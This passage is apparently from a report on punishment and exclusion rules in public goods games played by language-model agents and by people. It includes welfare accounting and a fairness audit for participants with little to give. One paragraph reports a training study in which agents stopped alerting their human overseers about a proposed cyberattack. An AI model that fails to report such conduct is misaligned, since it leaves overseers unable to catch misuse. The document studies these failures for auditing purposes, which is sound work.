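At a multiplier of 0.75, giving destroys value. If all six agents give away their 10 tokens, each gets back only 7.5. The evolved rules still required agents to give everything and to punish anyone who gave less, and these rules went from the best of the three to the worst. The voting agents could see the new multiplier and write rules to suit it. Niranjani and colleagues did not rerun the search at 0.75, which might have let the evolved rules adapt too.

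The evolved rules' score barely changed, even though agents following them earned half as much per round as before, because the score compares wealth with what the group would earn if everyone gave everything, and that benchmark fell along with the multiplier. Someone tracking only this score would not have noticed that the rules had begun to harm the group.

The score also shows how closely agents followed the evolved rules. With one removal every 10 rounds, the six agents play an average of 30 of the 40 rounds, so full contribution gives a productivity of 0.75 and a score of 0.475. The evolved rules averaged 0.472 at the original multiplier, so the agents contributed almost everything they could.

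It is less clear whether the threat of punishment contributed to this. The agents' first rule told them to contribute 10 tokens, and they may have simply followed that instruction. Recorded spending on punishment was zero in every public goods run. Running the evolved constitution without its punishment rule would have shown whether the threat mattered, but Niranjani and colleagues did not include that test.

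The record of zero punishment is doubtful. At a multiplier of 1, a token is worth the same to the group whether its owner gives or keeps it, so productivity should be 0.75 under any rules. It was 0.65 without rules and 0.73 with the voted ones, so tokens were being lost. Punishment is the only part of the published payoffs that destroys tokens, wiping out four for each one spent, but agents failing to make a valid move could also explain the loss. In either case, some of the evolved rules' advantage came from avoiding waste rather than from increasing contributions.

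### An agent with only 6 tokens

Every agent in this experiment received 10 tokens, so contributing less was always a choice. The following hypothetical example applies the evolved punishment rule to an agent that receives only 6.

Suppose the agent gives all 6 of its tokens and the other five agents each give all 10 of theirs. The fund is 56 × 1.5 = 84 tokens, so each agent receives 14. Because the agent gave less than 10, each of the others spends one token to punish it, and it loses 15 in total. It ends the round at −1, while the others end at 13. It is the only agent punished, although every agent gave all its tokens.

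The punishment is the same whether an agent falls short by one token or by ten, which leads to a strange ordering:

| Agent's tokens and contribution | Kept | From the fund | Punishment | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has 10, gives 10 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Has 10, gives nothing | 10 | 12.5 | −15 | 7.5 |
| Has 6, gives nothing | 6 | 12.5 | −15 | 3.5 |
| Has 6, gives 6 | 0 | 14 | −15 | −1 |

The rule deters an agent with 10 tokens, which loses 7.5 by free riding. But the agent with 6 tokens is punished whatever it gives, and each token it gives returns only 0.25, so it does best by giving nothing. The rule therefore discourages the one agent that was already contributing everything it could, and the fund shrinks from 84 to 75 if that agent responds to the incentive.

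Because agents punish what happened in the preceding round, the agent with 6 tokens would earn 14 in the first round and lose 1 in each of the next nine. After round 10, it would have 5 tokens and the others would have 131 each. The Overseer would then exclude it as the poorest player, making its loss permanent. Without punishment, all six would have had 140. The punishment rule would therefore have caused this agent's exclusion, even though its limit of one token per punisher seems mild.

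### How agents use the sanctions they have

A written rule may require punishment or only allow it. When agents are free to choose, their behaviour varies greatly from one language model to another.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents the same choices as the people in Gürerk's experiment, including whether to join the sanctioning group and whether to reward or punish its other members. A free rider is an agent that gave 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens:

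| Players | Average tokens given | Chose the sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Gürerk's experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
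| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Several of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were frequent free riders. Agents running o1-mini often explained that giving nothing would maximise their own payoff. But o3-mini at medium reasoning always chose the sanctioning group and never free rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run. The researchers ran these models in early 2025, so the figures may not carry over to newer ones.

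Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the reverse. The agents' enforcement may therefore be gentler on anyone who has little to give, because an agent that earns no rewards misses a bonus but keeps its share of the fund. The experiment did not test this, since all the agents had the same endowment.

Other models punished the wrong players. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a game much like Fehr and Gächter's with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each punishment point cost 1 token and took away 3. The second column below shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it gave:

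| Model size (billion parameters) | Extra punishment per extra token given | Change in final-round giving when agents could punish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | −2.20 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 0.41 | −2.18 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.51 |

At three of the model sizes, generous players received more punishment than stingy ones. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. The option to punish did not raise final-round giving at any size, whereas it raised giving by about 12 tokens in comparable human experiments. People who punish generous players are often taking revenge, but the agents' punishments were almost unrelated to the punishment they had received in the previous round. Two of the three models that targeted generous players already did so in round 1.

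Teo treats the targeting result as provisional because it changed direction between sizes and shifted considerably when the prompt used a different word for punishment. The software also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the true amount was probably higher. Even so, a designer should not assume that agents that can punish will target defectors.

A third experiment came out the other way. In Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents, all rewarded for the team's result. At intervals during training, they tested the model in a public goods game that was not part of the training:

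| Training step | Share of endowment given without punishment |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 186–200 | 50–53% |

When the game included a punishment stage, agents gave 94 to 97 percent throughout training. Without one, they still began generously, but from step 150 on, 71 percent of runs ended with nobody giving anything in the final round. Training had changed how willing the agents were to cooperate voluntarily, and a designer who tested them only with punishment available would have missed this. It is unclear from these levels of giving whether agents were punishing one another or whether the possibility of punishment was enough.

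Punishment sustained cooperation in one of these models and slightly reduced it in others. The models' size and training differed, as did the details of the game, so the experiments cannot isolate the cause. Because the results varied, a designer has to test a written rule with the model that will follow it, and again whenever that model changes.

None of these experiments gave some agents less to contribute than others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) did study inequality among language-model agents, by letting one of four act last and take more from a common pool. When that agent could take everything left, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by an average of 73 percent across eleven models. But the weaker agents had no way to sanction it, so the study does not show whether they would have restrained it with sanctions or whether it would have used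 sanctions against them.

### What readers can and cannot check

Kumar and colleagues argue that people can inspect and change evolved rules, and the punishment rule in the public goods game supports this. Anyone who reads the rule can see that the threshold is 10 tokens regardless of an agent's endowment, with no exception for an agent unable to reach it. They can work out what would happen to an agent with 6 tokens before running a simulation.

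The full rule given to the agents calls for punishing any agent that contributes fewer than 10 tokens. A table of sample rules in Niranjani and colleagues' paper shortens this to punishing "non-contributors", which suggests that an agent giving 6 or 9 tokens would be safe.

The text of a constitution also omits whatever the simulation does on its own. The Overseer, which was part of the program, excluded more agents than any written rule did. The voted constitutions contained penalties and safety nets that no program carried out. An auditor needs to find out who or what applies each sanction or protection in the text, and then check the program for sanctions that the text leaves out.

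We can't know how agents will apply a written rule until they act. If two players fall short under the evolved rule, each punisher has to choose between them, and all the punishers might choose the same one. Teo's smaller models targeted generous players without being instructed to. Agents may also fail to report a breach. In another of Zarov and colleagues' tests, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It kept refusing, but the share of runs in which any agent alerted the humans in charge fell from 77 percent early in training to between 0 and 3 percent from step 150 onward.

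Checking for such failures requires a record of each punishment, including who imposed it, what the target had contributed and what it could have contributed. Agents in Niranjani and colleagues' game could see one another's contributions and accumulated wealth, which was enough because everyone received 10 tokens a round. If endowments differed, a punisher could not tell from those two figures alone whether a contribution of 6 was everything an agent had received that round.

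## Measuring what exclusion costs

A complete list of who excluded whom doesn't show how much people lost as a result. The excluded person loses payoff, and the others may lose whatever that person would have contributed. These losses have to be weighed against the extra contributions that people make because they fear exclusion. A designer can measure all of these in the game's payoff units, as long as every figure covers the same rounds and is measured against the same baseline.

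### The excluded player's loss

For one player, the loss is

L = sum of (p* − p)

Here p is the player's actual payoff in a round, and p* is what the player would have received in the comparison case, for example if the rule had never excluded it. The sum runs from the first round of exclusion to the end of the game. It includes rounds after the player returns because a player that comes back with a smaller endowment has less to give and may keep receiving less.

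The number of rounds until return is worth reporting separately, as is the player's capacity just before and after the exclusion. A late, generous offer can bring L close to zero without helping a player who ran out of money while waiting.

In the public goods game with four players, each player has 10 coins, and every coin given returns 0.4 coins to each player. If all four give everything, each gets 16 coins. If one player is excluded, so that it keeps its 10 coins but neither gives nor receives, the other three get 12 each. Every round of exclusion therefore costs the excluded player 6 coins and the others 4 each. The others bear two-thirds of the total loss of 18 coins.

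In a 20-round game, a group with one permanent exclusion starting in round 6 loses 270 coins over the remaining 15 rounds. A group with five separate two-round exclusions loses 180 coins. If each returning player has only 5 coins in the first round back, the second group loses another 8 coins each time, for a total of 220. Counting exclusions would make the second group look five times worse, even though it loses less.

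### Whether exclusion pays for the group

If the excluded player would instead have kept its coins, the other three get 12 each whether it is in or out. Excluding a committed free rider costs that player 12 coins a round, reducing its payoff from 22 to 10. The others get no direct benefit, so any gain for the group has to come from deterrence.

In a common pool, or a fund that only active players divide, the others also take over the excluded player's share. The full account is

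G = D + S − F − P − L

G is the group's net gain compared with having no exclusion rule. D is what everyone together would gain if the threat of exclusion worked and no one had to be excluded. S is the excluded player's share that the others take over, and F is what they lose because that player no longer contributes. P is the loss from voting, monitoring and punishing. L is what excluded players lose compared with never having been excluded.

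Suppose the same four players play 20 rounds and, without the rule, would give 3 of their 10 coins on average. With the rule, one player keeps its coins in round 1, and the others pay 1 coin each to vote it out. From then on, every active player gives all its coins.

| Rule | Excluded player's total | Each other player's total | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 236 | 236 | 944 |
| Exclusion for two rounds | 314 | 307 | 1,235 |
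| Permanent exclusion | 212 | 239 | 929 |

D is 330 coins under either exclusion rule. With a two-round exclusion, the group loses 24 coins of benefit from the missing contributions, 12 coins of the excluded player's own payoff and 3 coins in voting costs, for a net gain of 291 coins. Even the excluded player ends up better off than without the rule. With a permanent exclusion, these losses are 228, 114 and 3 coins, and the group ends up 15 coins worse off than without the rule. Three of the four players still gain slightly and would vote for the rule.

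Deterrence, D, is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on what people would have done without the rule. In a simulation, a designer can estimate S, F and L by saving the game just before an exclusion, then continuing it many times with and without that exclusion. Estimating D requires separate groups that never had the rule. People cannot replay a round, so the cleanest method with them is to randomly spare some of the players the rule would exclude. Comparing excluded players with everyone else does not separate the effect of exclusion from the effect of the behaviour that led to it.

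### Choosing the comparison

The excluded player in the example can appear to have lost or gained, depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Payoff in the comparison | Difference after two rounds out | Difference after permanent exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never excluded, with the others still cooperating | 326 | −12 | −114 |
| The same group with no exclusion rule | 236 | +78 | −24 |
| Life outside the group from the start | 200 | +114 | +12 |

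The loss from the sanction is the difference between what the excluded player earned and what it would have earned had it never been excluded, and this figure belongs in L. Comparing two rules is the right way to choose between them. Comparing the player's earnings with what it would have earned outside the group shows only whether joining was worthwhile. Permanent exclusion looks harmless in this last comparison, because the player profited from one round of free riding before the others voted it out.

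How much excluded players receive also depends heavily on the setting. Most experimenters pay them something every round, but a player excluded from Koster and colleagues' common pool receives nothing.

### What the usual measures miss

Three invented games with a pool like theirs show how the standard measures can mislead. In all three, the four players keep 12 units each for the first four rounds. In the first game, they continue this way until round 40. In the second, three players are excluded from round 5 onward, and the fourth keeps 55 units a round. In the third, everyone keeps everything in round 5 and the pool collapses.

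| Game | Total surplus | Gini coefficient | Average active players | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four stay in | 1,920 | 0 | 4 | 480 |
| Three are out from round 5 | 2,172 | 0.68 | 1.3 | 48 |
| The pool collapses | 392 | 0 | 0.5 | 98 |

Total surplus, and therefore the average payoff, is highest in the game that excludes three of the four players. The Gini coefficient correctly shows that this game is unequal, but it scores the collapse as perfectly equal. The three excluded players would have been better off in the collapse, where they would have taken 98 units each.

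Koster and colleagues also reported the average number of players receiving an offer, which distinguishes the first game from the other two. But that average, like the peace score in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, does not show how exclusion is spread among the players. The lowest payoff and the number of rounds each participant missed provide that information.

Averages can also hide some people's losses in real data. *Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups* (Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez, 2021) reports an experiment in which groups of four students chose between producing and stealing, and some groups could vote to exclude one another for a period. Average earnings were €16.48 without exclusion and €15.88 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the less productive players' earnings fell from €16.06 to €14.16.

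### When players quit

Excluded people may also disappear from the data. In Koster and colleagues' experiments, when a player missed the 90-second limit twice, the software replaced them with a bot that responded at random. The researchers then left out every game in which a player had dropped out, about 10 percent of the total.

Someone who receives nothing has nothing to decide and earns nothing by staying, so exclusion could cause people to quit. If it does, games with long exclusions are more likely to be missing from the data, and the remaining games make the rule look less harsh than it was.

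Koster and colleagues analysed 160 games in their first experiment. If 10 percent of the games started in that experiment were also missing from the analysis, about 18 were left out. All four players were still active at the end of 22 of the planner's 40 games, or 55 percent. In the worst case, if every missing game was one of the planner's and excluded at least one player, the true figure would be 22 of 58, or 38 percent. This is unlikely, but publishing the number of dropouts under each rule would narrow the range.

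The omission also affects training. Virtual players that learn only from completed games never quit, so a planner trained on them cannot learn that exclusion might drive people away permanently. A designer should keep the data up to the moment a player leaves, record whether that player was excluded at the time, and count leaving as an outcome of the rule.

### How much the threat of expulsion raises contributions

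Experiments with people give some idea of how large these terms are. *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested expulsion on 128 students in groups of 16. Each student received 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 periods, and every dollar given to the group returned 0.2 to each member. After seeing what everyone had given, members could vote to expel people. If at least half agreed, the expelled member moved to a second group for the rest of the game, where the endowment was 5 instead of 10, and everyone who had voted for the expulsion paid 0.25.

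Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 percent of the endowment in the first period to 8 percent in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, those still in the main group gave 83 percent in the first period and 98 percent by the twelfth. The higher first-period contributions came before anyone had voted, so the threat of expulsion must have caused them. Votes that fell short of a majority also worked as warnings, and people who received them gave more in the next period.

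These groups expelled an average of 4.5 members. Groups that started with the expulsion rule expelled an average of 2.25, then 1.25 when they played under it again. Voters accurately targeted low contributors, but most of the members they expelled had been giving something, just over 6 dollars on average in their last period. In a group of 16, continued giving at that level would have been worth 18 dollars a period to the other members, far more than the votes cost.

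In a main group of 12 that contributed nearly everything, each member earned about 24 dollars a period. Most expelled members soon stopped contributing to their new group and earned about 5 dollars, roughly 19 less than if they had stayed and cooperated. But in the later periods without expulsion, average earnings were at most about 14 dollars, so the expelled lost at most about 9 compared with having no rule. Average earnings, including those of the expelled, were higher in every game with expulsion than in any game without it.

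Large groups can spare a member more easily than small ones. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (2005; journal version 2010), Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero put 96 students in groups of six. Each student received 10 tokens a round, and every token put into a shared fund returned 0.6 tokens to each member. Members could vote someone out for the rest of the ten-round game, and that person kept their 10 tokens each round but received nothing from the fund. In a fully cooperating group, one exclusion lowers total earnings from 216 tokens a round to 160. The excluded member loses 26 tokens and the other five lose 6 each.

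Groups used the sanction anyway, excluding 33 of the 96 participants. Average contributions among the remaining members rose above 80 percent of the endowment after the first few rounds. Counting excluded members as contributing nothing lowers the average to about 70 percent, still well above the game without exclusion, where contributions fell sharply. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues conclude that exclusion raised net earnings significantly, but the difference was significant only at the 7 percent level when they compared whole-game group averages that included the excluded members.

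Exclusion can also cost money to run. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2020) had groups of five vote before each of four five-round phases on whether to allow exclusion. Excluded members returned in the next phase. The option was free in some groups, but in others it reduced everyone's endowment from 10 tokens to 8. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so members had to give 2 more tokens each to break even, and more if they excluded anyone.

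As groups gained experience, the share choosing the free option rose from 30 percent in the first phase to 96 percent in the last, and the share choosing the costly one rose from 4 to 52 percent. Contributions were higher when exclusion was available, by about 80 percent according to Baier and colleagues. Part of that increase came from removing low contributors from the average, but high contributors also kept up their giving better. To check whether the rule had simply attracted cooperative groups, Dannenberg and colleagues imposed the same sequence of games on other groups. These contributed almost as much, which is encouraging for designers whose participants won't vote on the rule.

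### Short and long exclusions compared

Solda and Villeval, who varied the length of exclusion, had 208 participants play in groups of four over 20 periods. Members decided how much of a shared account to take, up to 20 units each, and every unit they left paid 0.4 to each active member. Two votes were enough to exclude someone, voting was free, and an excluded member received 10 units a period. The last row of this table follows from their earnings figures:

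| | No exclusion | One period | Three periods | Group chose one to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units left in the account, out of 20 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 15.0 | 12.7 |
| Average earnings while active | 21.9 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Average earnings, everyone included | 21.9 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of periods spent excluded | 0% | 22% | 23% | 23% |

Tripling the length of exclusions increased cooperation. It did not increase the total time people spent excluded, because groups excluded members much less often. When excluded members were counted, exclusion did not reliably change earnings under any version of the rule, so the gains from deterrence roughly offset the losses. Counting only active members makes exclusion appear to raise earnings by 13 to 20 percent.

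Kittel and Neuhofer's *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game* compared permanent exclusion with exclusion for one period. According to Baier and colleagues' summary, contributions were higher when exclusion was permanent. This supports long exclusions only if the extra contributions exceed what excluded players lose and what they would have contributed had they stayed.

### What people do after they return

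People generally behaved better when they came back. Solda and Villeval found that the amount returning members took, compared with just before their exclusion, fell by 5.2 units after one period out and 6.0 after three, relative to the change among people who had stayed in. When the experimenters had fixed the length of the exclusion, members returning after three periods took about 4 units less than those returning after one. But when the group had chosen the length, members excluded for longer took about 3 units more.

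Baier and colleagues found a similar improvement. Players could use up to 10 tokens a period to steal, and those excluded for one period then used 1.1 fewer than before, relative to the others. Neither result is entirely due to exclusion, because groups tend to exclude people after an unusually selfish period, and some of those people would have behaved better next time anyway.

Many returning members also took revenge. When exclusions were fixed at one period, 43 percent voted to exclude everyone else as soon as they were back. When exclusions were fixed at three periods, 27 percent did, although the difference disappeared once Solda and Villeval controlled for other factors. When groups could choose the length, only 8 percent of those excluded for one period did this, compared with about half of those excluded for longer. Solda and Villeval suggest that people saw a short exclusion as lenient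 when the group could have chosen a longer one. These votes harm the group more than the original sanction if they lead to further exclusions.

The other players do not always forgive, either. In Baier and colleagues' experiment, each past exclusion raised the share of possible votes against a player by 12 percentage points, after accounting for how much that player had stolen in the current period. The result held when they accounted for the player's average theft instead, and they call the effect a stigma. One exclusion can lead to another, through revenge or stigma, and a designer who measures the harm only up to readmission will miss this.

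### When more cooperation means less welfare

Theory gives another reason not to judge a rule by how many people cooperate. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models an institution that spends θ on punishing each defector, who loses aθ. The paper defines social welfare as everyone's payoffs minus the institution's spending, so each punishment reduces welfare by (1 + a)θ.

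In one of their games, cooperating costs a player c and gives another player b. If i of N players cooperate, welfare is

W = i(b − c) − (N − i)(1 + a)θ

Suppose there are 100 players, b − c is 1 and a is 3. If 60 cooperate without any punishment, welfare is 60. If the institution spends 0.5 on punishing each defector and 90 cooperate, welfare rises to 90 − 10 × 2 = 70. If doubling the spending adds only 3 more cooperators, welfare falls to 93 − 7 × 4 = 65. In the model, higher spending always makes cooperation more common in the long run, so a designer who maximised cooperation alone would always have a reason to spend more. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the spending that maximises welfare is either zero or close to a value given by a simple formula.

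The formula treats whatever the defector loses as destroyed. If a fine goes into the shared fund instead, the others gain what the defector loses, and only the institution's spending reduces welfare. The model also assumes that every player can cooperate and may start doing so by copying someone who earns more. Punishing a participant who could never contribute would reduce welfare by (1 + a)θ every round, without any gain from deterrence.

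### Costs that no game measures

Most of these experimenters guaranteed excluded players an income or let them return after a short time. Players in Koster and colleagues' common pool could be left with nothing for the rest of the game, but they risked only a bonus on top of a base payment. Dannenberg and colleagues call their version conservative because the group could withdraw its benefits but not a member's livelihood. Outside the laboratory, someone who loses access to a fishery or a work platform may also lose a home, and later chances to cooperate don't make up for that loss.

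The payoffs also don't measure how exclusion feels. Solda and Villeval cite research linking exclusion to anger, lower self-esteem and, if it lasts, depression. In real exclusions, it also matters that people can lose skills while they are away and pick up habits from others who are excluded. Solda and Villeval deliberately removed both effects from their experiment. Excluded participants stayed at the same screens and could watch their group's decisions while they waited.

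The threat of exclusion may also damage trust among people who are never excluded. In the last period of Cinyabuguma and colleagues' game, when members could no longer expel anyone, contributions fell sharply. They had fallen much less at the end of earlier experiments in which people could talk to one another or high contributors played together. The researchers conclude that relying on the threat had kept members from learning to trust one another. In a 15-period game, this harm appears only at the very end, but a group that had to keep cooperating after its rule lapsed would suffer it for much longer.

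## Testing whether low-capacity participants are treated fairly

A rule can raise the average payoff while mainly excluding people who had little to give. Records of contributions and exclusions alone won't reveal this, since they don't show whether someone was unable to contribute or refused to.

### A game in which some players cannot cooperate

In Oin, Zou and Wang's network game, each of the 50 players is the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours, so a player with d neighbours belongs to d + 1 pools. To cooperate, a player must hold at least d + 1 units, and it contributes those units plus half of anything above them. A player with less cannot make a smaller contribution, and the simulation counts it as a defector.

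Every player also uses up d units a round, plus 5 percent of whatever it holds beyond that. All players start with 20 units, but because of these fixed needs, the units last much longer for some than for others. Under shares by amount, a defector receives nothing from any pool. The game's formulas then give the number of rounds a player can defect before it is too poor to cooperate:

| Neighbours | Units needed to cooperate | Units used up in the first round | Rounds of defection that lead to the trap |
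|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.9 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 20 | 19.1 | 1 |

This poverty trap explains why shares by amount produced such high inequality and kept only about half of the players cooperating. Equal shares usually left everyone equally poor, but in one type of random network the Gini coefficient approached 1 because a few players held everything that was left.

Minimum requirements can also change how inequality affects the whole group. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports experiments and models in which inequality could raise the group's total payoff when returns grew in proportion to contributions, but lowered it when returns depended on reaching a threshold.

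### An audit in seven steps

A designer can check for unfair treatment of low-capacity participants with the following audit:

1. Record each participant's capacity separately from its contribution.
2. Compare the exclusion rates of low- and high-capacity participants who made the same relative contribution.
3. Freeze the rule and replay the same behaviour with only the capacity changed.
4. Insert a participant that gives all it can but stays below the rule's threshold.
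5. Count how many exclusions fall on participants who gave most of what they had.
6. Compare how long excluded participants wait before they return.
7. Calculate the uncertainty from differences between groups, since players in the same game affect one another.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a designer has records from 50 groups in which some players receive 5 coins a round and others receive 10. From each group, the designer picks 20 cases in which a low-capacity player gave 4 of its 5 coins and 20 in which a high-capacity player gave 8 of its 10, for a total of 1,000 cases of each kind. A case counts as an exclusion if the player's next share is too small for the player to take part.

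### Comparing people who made the same effort

The rule excluded the low-capacity player in 120 cases and the high-capacity player in 30. All of them gave 80 percent, but the low-capacity players were four times as likely to be excluded, a gap of 9 percentage points.

Comparing exclusion rates across all players, regardless of how much they gave, could hide this gap. Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), in *On a Mechanism that Improves Efficiency and Reduces Inequality*, found that people gave a larger fraction of their endowment when they were poor than when rich. Suppose the low-capacity players always give 80 percent, but the high-capacity players give only 20 percent half the time, and the rule excludes them in 21 percent of those cases. Their overall exclusion rate is then also 12 percent, so the rule looks even-handed.

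The designer needs to record each player's capacity at the start of the game, to assign the player to a group, and again in each round, to show how much the player could have given. If the designer sorts players by current capacity alone, the low-capacity group will include both players who started with little and players the rule impoverished because they defected.

### Changing only the capacity

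Low-capacity players may differ from the others in ways that the matched comparison misses, such as their earlier contributions. The designer can remove these differences by replaying the records through the frozen rule, for example to see how it would have treated a player who gave 8 of 10 coins if that player had given 4 of 5. If exclusions rise from 30 to 110 per 1,000 in the replay, capacity accounts for 80 of the 90 extra exclusions in the example, and something else accounts for the other 10.

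This replay keeps the fraction constant and changes the number of coins given. The designer could instead keep the number constant, so that the player gives 8 coins out of 8. A rule based on the number of coins responds only to the first replay, while a rule based on the fraction responds only to the second. The designer should therefore choose the version that matches the intended meaning of equal effort before looking at the results.

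The same method works when a language model makes the decisions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) changed details such as names and pronouns in call transcripts while keeping the substance, then compared the model's judgments. Some versions added the worker's past performance scores. Past performance matters in an allocation rule too, because a history of small contributions can reveal low capacity even after the designer removes the endowment from the input.

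Language models can also give different answers to identical inputs. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical agents, recommends measuring how often this happens before attributing a changed outcome to bias. If 7 percent of decisions change when the input stays the same, it is only weak evidence of unfairness that 8 percent change when a participant's capacity is altered.

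When Oin and colleagues changed how wealthy one player appeared, they measured only how unequally the planner divided the pool. An audit should also record that player's own share, because the division becomes more unequal whether the planner favours or cuts off that player.

Some training methods guarantee that agents receive the same treatment if they swap places. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes one that reduces unfairness from unequal roles. The guarantee rules out favouritism based on a player's label or seat number, but a rule that meets it can still treat a player who contributes 4 of 5 coins worse than one who contributes 8 of 10, although both give the same share.

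A replay covers only situations close to those in the records. The designer should therefore add two scripted players with 10 coins each, one that must spend 8 on medicine and gives the other 2, and one that gives 2 and keeps 8. Both give less than half their endowment, which puts them below the voting planner's threshold. If a rule treats the two alike throughout the game, it isn't distinguishing inability from refusal.

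A scripted player keeps giving no matter what happens, but a real one may stop. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) models agents that work toward the nearest target above their current skill, but only if they can reach it. An agent with a skill of 3 that can improve by at most 2 makes no effort if the only target is 6. Adding a target of 5 brings it up to 5, but an agent with a skill of 4 that would have reached 6 now stops at 5 too. If a threshold is out of reach for a low-capacity participant, the group therefore loses whatever that participant would have given, but lowering the threshold may reduce what others give.

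### Wrongful exclusions and the wait to return

In the example, 150 exclusions were of players who had given 80 percent of their endowment. If the rule made 500 exclusions in all, and nobody else it excluded had given most of their coins, 30 percent of its exclusions were wrongful in this sense. The designer also needs to know how often people who give most of what they have are excluded, which here is 150 in 2,000 cases, or 7.5 percent. If the rule excluded another 1,000 free riders, the wrongful share of exclusions would drop to 10 percent without helping anyone who had been wrongly excluded.

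The gap widens when the audit includes the length of exclusions. Suppose low-capacity players wait 6 rounds to return and high-capacity players wait 2. For every 1,000 cases, low-capacity players lose 720 rounds and high-capacity players lose 60, so a fourfold difference in exclusions becomes a twelvefold difference in missed rounds. When games end before some players return, the designer can compare the fraction of excluded players in each group who return within a fixed number of rounds.

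A player's return should count only if the player receives enough to take part. In Oin and colleagues' network, an offer of 10 units would let a penniless player with 2 neighbours cooperate again, but one with 19 neighbours would still be trapped. Each player's loss, measured as in the previous section, shows whether the terms of return made up for the wait.

### How certain the gap is

Members of a group draw on the same pool and respond to one another, so exclusions tend to cluster within groups. If the 2,000 cases were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 9-point gap would run from about 7 to 11 points. Suppose instead that 6 of the 50 groups produced all 120 low-capacity exclusions, 20 in each, while the 30 high-capacity exclusions came from 30 different groups. An interval based on how much the within-group gap varies from one group to another would then run from just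 below zero to about 18 points. The evidence of unfair treatment would be much weaker, although the totals are the same.

Experiments with language-model agents can look larger than they are for the same reason. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports 108 games in which ten agents played ten rounds, a total of 10,800 decisions. But the games were divided among 36 conditions, so each condition had only three independent sessions.

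The effect is probably also visible in a large study of punishment. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) found that punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points based on 53,973 decisions. If those decisions had been independent and split evenly between games with and without punishment, the standard error would have been at most about 0.43 points. Differences between the many versions of the game may explain part of the excess.

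### A learned rule that depends on position

Oin and colleagues rewarded their planner only for the average amount that players held. In 200-round games, its success depended on whether they encouraged it to imitate three hand-written rules for the first half of training. Cooperation averaged 94 percent in eight runs with this encouragement and 5 percent in eight runs without it.

To find out what the planner had learned, they approximated its decisions as a mixture of three ways to divide each pool: by contribution, equally, or entirely to the player at the centre. In the version for uneven networks, the weights depend on how many neighbours the central player has and how much the pool's members hold on average. These are some of the weights:

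| Neighbours of the central player | Average holding in the pool | By contribution | Equally | To the central player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Under 67 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| 2 | 67 to 253 | 51% | 2% | 47% |
| 3 | Under 68 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 4 to 6 | Under 67 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 7 to 19 | Under 83 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 7 to 19 | Over 407 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

A player who has two neighbours and contributes nothing still gets about 17 percent of its own pool when the pool's members are poor, and 47 percent when they hold somewhat more. This gives players on the edge of the network a way out of the poverty trap. Players in the middle receive shares based almost entirely on what they contribute. The pools around the best-connected players are shared more equally, so those players accumulate less.

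The protection has a gap when the central player has three neighbours and the average holding is between 266 and 385 units, because the rule then divides the pool entirely by contribution. A central player with no units gets nothing from that pool, although its neighbours are well off. It might receive something from its neighbours' pools, depending on how many neighbours they have. One trapped player among 50 would still leave the cooperation rate at 98 percent, so the fourth step of the audit should include a player in this position.

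On networks with a few highly connected players, the degree-based rule's Gini coefficient was 0.28, the same as Oin and colleagues found when they made everyone cooperate and divided every pool equally. Players with more neighbours draw on more pools. According to the formula for this ideal case, a player with 19 neighbours ends with about 1,767 units and one with 2 neighbours with about 267. The degree-based rule therefore kept cooperation high without adding to the inequality that comes from position, but did not remove it.

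Oin and colleagues then tested the rules on new networks for 20,000 rounds. The original planner's performance deteriorated on two of the four network types, and inequality rose markedly. The degree-based rule maintained high cooperation on all four. A simpler rule that ignored the number of neighbours worked well only where everyone had the same number, so information about position was necessary.

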